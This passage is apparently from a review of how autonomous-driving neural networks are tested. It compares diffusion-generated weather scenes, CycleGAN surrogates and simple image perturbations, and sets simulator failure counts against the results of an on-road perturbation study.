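- Inpainting uses the simulator's exact map of which pixels show road. The model keeps those pixels and repaints the rest to match a written description.
- Inpainting with refinement then adds some noise to the whole inpainted picture and removes it again, so that the road and its new surroundings match better. An outline of the original picture's edges guides this step, but the road can change slightly.

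An automatic check uses a segmentation network to mark the road pixels in the original and new pictures, and rejects the new picture if the similarity of the two road shapes is below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rejected about 48% of the instruction-edited pictures, 12% of the refined ones and less than 1% of the inpainted ones. Keeping the original pixels therefore helps keep the expected answer valid, as it does for digits.

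People also compared 108 pairs of pictures and reached a clear verdict on 87. The check had accepted 51 of those pairs, and people thought the road had changed in three of them (6%). It had rejected the other 36, and people saw no change in 16 of them. The check is strict, so it rejects some good pictures but accepts few bad ones.

Diffusion models are too slow to run at every step of a drive, and they may draw consecutive frames quite differently. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a smaller network, a CycleGAN, for each condition to imitate the diffusion model's edits. Each CycleGAN took about four hours of computing to train. The table gives the minutes per test drive in two simulators.

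| | Udacity, one camera | CARLA, three cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Instruction-editing | 76.9 | 150.7 |
| Inpainting | 53.2 | 358.5 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 74.1 | 474.5 |
| CycleGAN | 16.0 | 19.9 |

The CycleGAN adds only 2% to the time a drive takes in the Udacity simulator and 20% in CARLA. But it redraws the whole image, whereas inpainting keeps the road pixels unchanged, so the automatic check is the only safeguard against unwanted changes to the road.

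### What the generated conditions exposed

Baresi and colleagues ran 108 drives in the Udacity simulator, one for each combination of four networks, nine conditions and three editing methods. They sorted the conditions by how badly a VAE trained on the networks' training images reconstructed them. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were closest to the training data, and dust storm, forest and night scenes were furthest away. The drives produced 600 failures.

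| Editing method | Close to the training data | In between | Far away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The simulator's own conditions, which include rain, snow and fog, produced 31 failures. Baresi and colleagues report 20 times more failures with the generated conditions, but they don't say how many drives the 31 failures came from. With 16 drives, for example, the simulator's own conditions would have caused 1.9 failures per drive, compared with 5.6 for the generated conditions and 2.6 for the two inpainting methods alone.

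Instruction-editing found over two-thirds of the failures, but people rated its pictures as the least realistic. Its most distant scenes were also much further from the training data than those of the other methods. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the lack of realism may itself cause the networks to make errors. The road check can't prevent such errors because it compares only the shape of the road.

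In tests in the CARLA simulator, InterFuser, which combines three cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, had 25 red-light violations and three collisions under the generated conditions and none under the default conditions. The check also covered traffic lights, but a segmentation map shows where a light is and not its colour. The CycleGAN could therefore have turned a red light grey or green without failing the check, so someone would have to inspect those 25 cases before blaming InterFuser.

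### Do learned scenes look more real?

There is little evidence that learned scenes look more realistic than images made with simple transformations. Baresi and colleagues asked people to rate 18 pictures from each editing method on a five-point scale. Both kinds of inpainting scored higher than instruction-editing, and refinement helped slightly. The survey also included simulator pictures and real photographs, but no pictures with rain or fog added by filters, as in DeepTest.

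Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of image change from earlier work and removed those that produced unsuitable driving pictures. They rejected style transfer for its exaggerated textures and colours, and CycleGAN because it works only on pictures like those it was trained on. The objection to CycleGAN doesn't apply to Baresi and colleagues' version, which they trained on pictures from the simulator they used it in. Lambertenghi and colleagues also rejected several geometric changes that DeepTest uses, including rotation and shearing, because even a person may not be able to tell how to steer from the changed picture. So both learned and hand-written changes can invalidate the expected answer, and which change is used matters more than whether a model learned it.

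### From single pictures to a whole drive

Suppose a car travels at 20 km/h and its network processes 30 pictures per second, so the car moves about 19 cm between pictures. If the network's errors keep the car pointing 3 degrees too far left, it drifts about 1 cm per picture and is almost a metre off course after 100 pictures. If the errors alternate between 3 degrees left and 3 degrees right, the car stays within about a centimetre of its line. The mean squared error is the same in both cases. In a real drive, the network's errors also change the pictures it receives next, and its response to those pictures may correct the errors or make them worse.

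*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) examined whether tests on recorded data are enough. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) later investigated the same question in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. They took their image perturbations from the library that *PerturbationDrive* (2026) combines with evolutionary search in several simulators. They first altered 3,840 recorded images and measured how much the steering network's output changed. Then they altered the live camera feed while the network drove at 20 km/h, starting at the highest of five severity levels.

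| Change | Average squared change in steering, recorded pictures | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 0.80 | finished at the highest level |
| Histogram equalisation (evens out brightness) | 0.65 | finished at the highest level, with very jerky steering |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | failed at the three highest levels |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | failed at the three highest levels |
| High-pass filter (keeps mainly edges) | 0.10 | collided near the end at the highest level |

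Across all the camera changes, the rank correlation between the error on recorded pictures and the failure rate on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. A developer could therefore use recorded pictures to choose which changes to test first on the road, but not to declare the others safe. Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that none of the five worst changes on recorded pictures were among the five worst on the road. That comparison is less informative, because each change seems to have been tested in only one drive at each severity level, so dozens of failures tie for worst.

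The correlation was weaker, at 0.40, for a second system that detects obstacles with LiDAR. One method of thinning out the laser points preserved at least 94% of the detections but led to collisions at two of three levels. Another method lost up to 35% of the detections and caused no failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles sometimes disappeared from the detections for a few frames and then reappeared. The planning program has to react to these gaps, but they don't show up in an average over the recording.

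Lambertenghi and colleagues could not test the camera fog on the road because it took 288 milliseconds per picture to compute, far over the limit of 33 milliseconds. They also didn't test any generated scenes, and Baresi and colleagues didn't test simple transformations, so neither experiment shows which kind of change better predicts real failures.

Simple changes were still useful for retraining. Lambertenghi and colleagues fine-tuned the steering network on altered pictures and drove it on a wet road, with mud on the windscreen, in low sun and with real raindrops. The retrained network finished all 12 drives, while the original finished one. They did not compare it with a network given the same amount of extra training on unaltered pictures, and all the drives took place on the street where the training data came from. Even so, the altered pictures evidently helped without looking like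 real weather.

Baresi and colleagues retrained their networks on generated scenes, which reduced failures in the simulator's own conditions by 35.2% on average. The diffusion models hadn't produced those conditions, so the improvement extended beyond the models' own pictures. But neither this reduction nor the 11 additional completed drives on a street shows which kind of picture is better for retraining.
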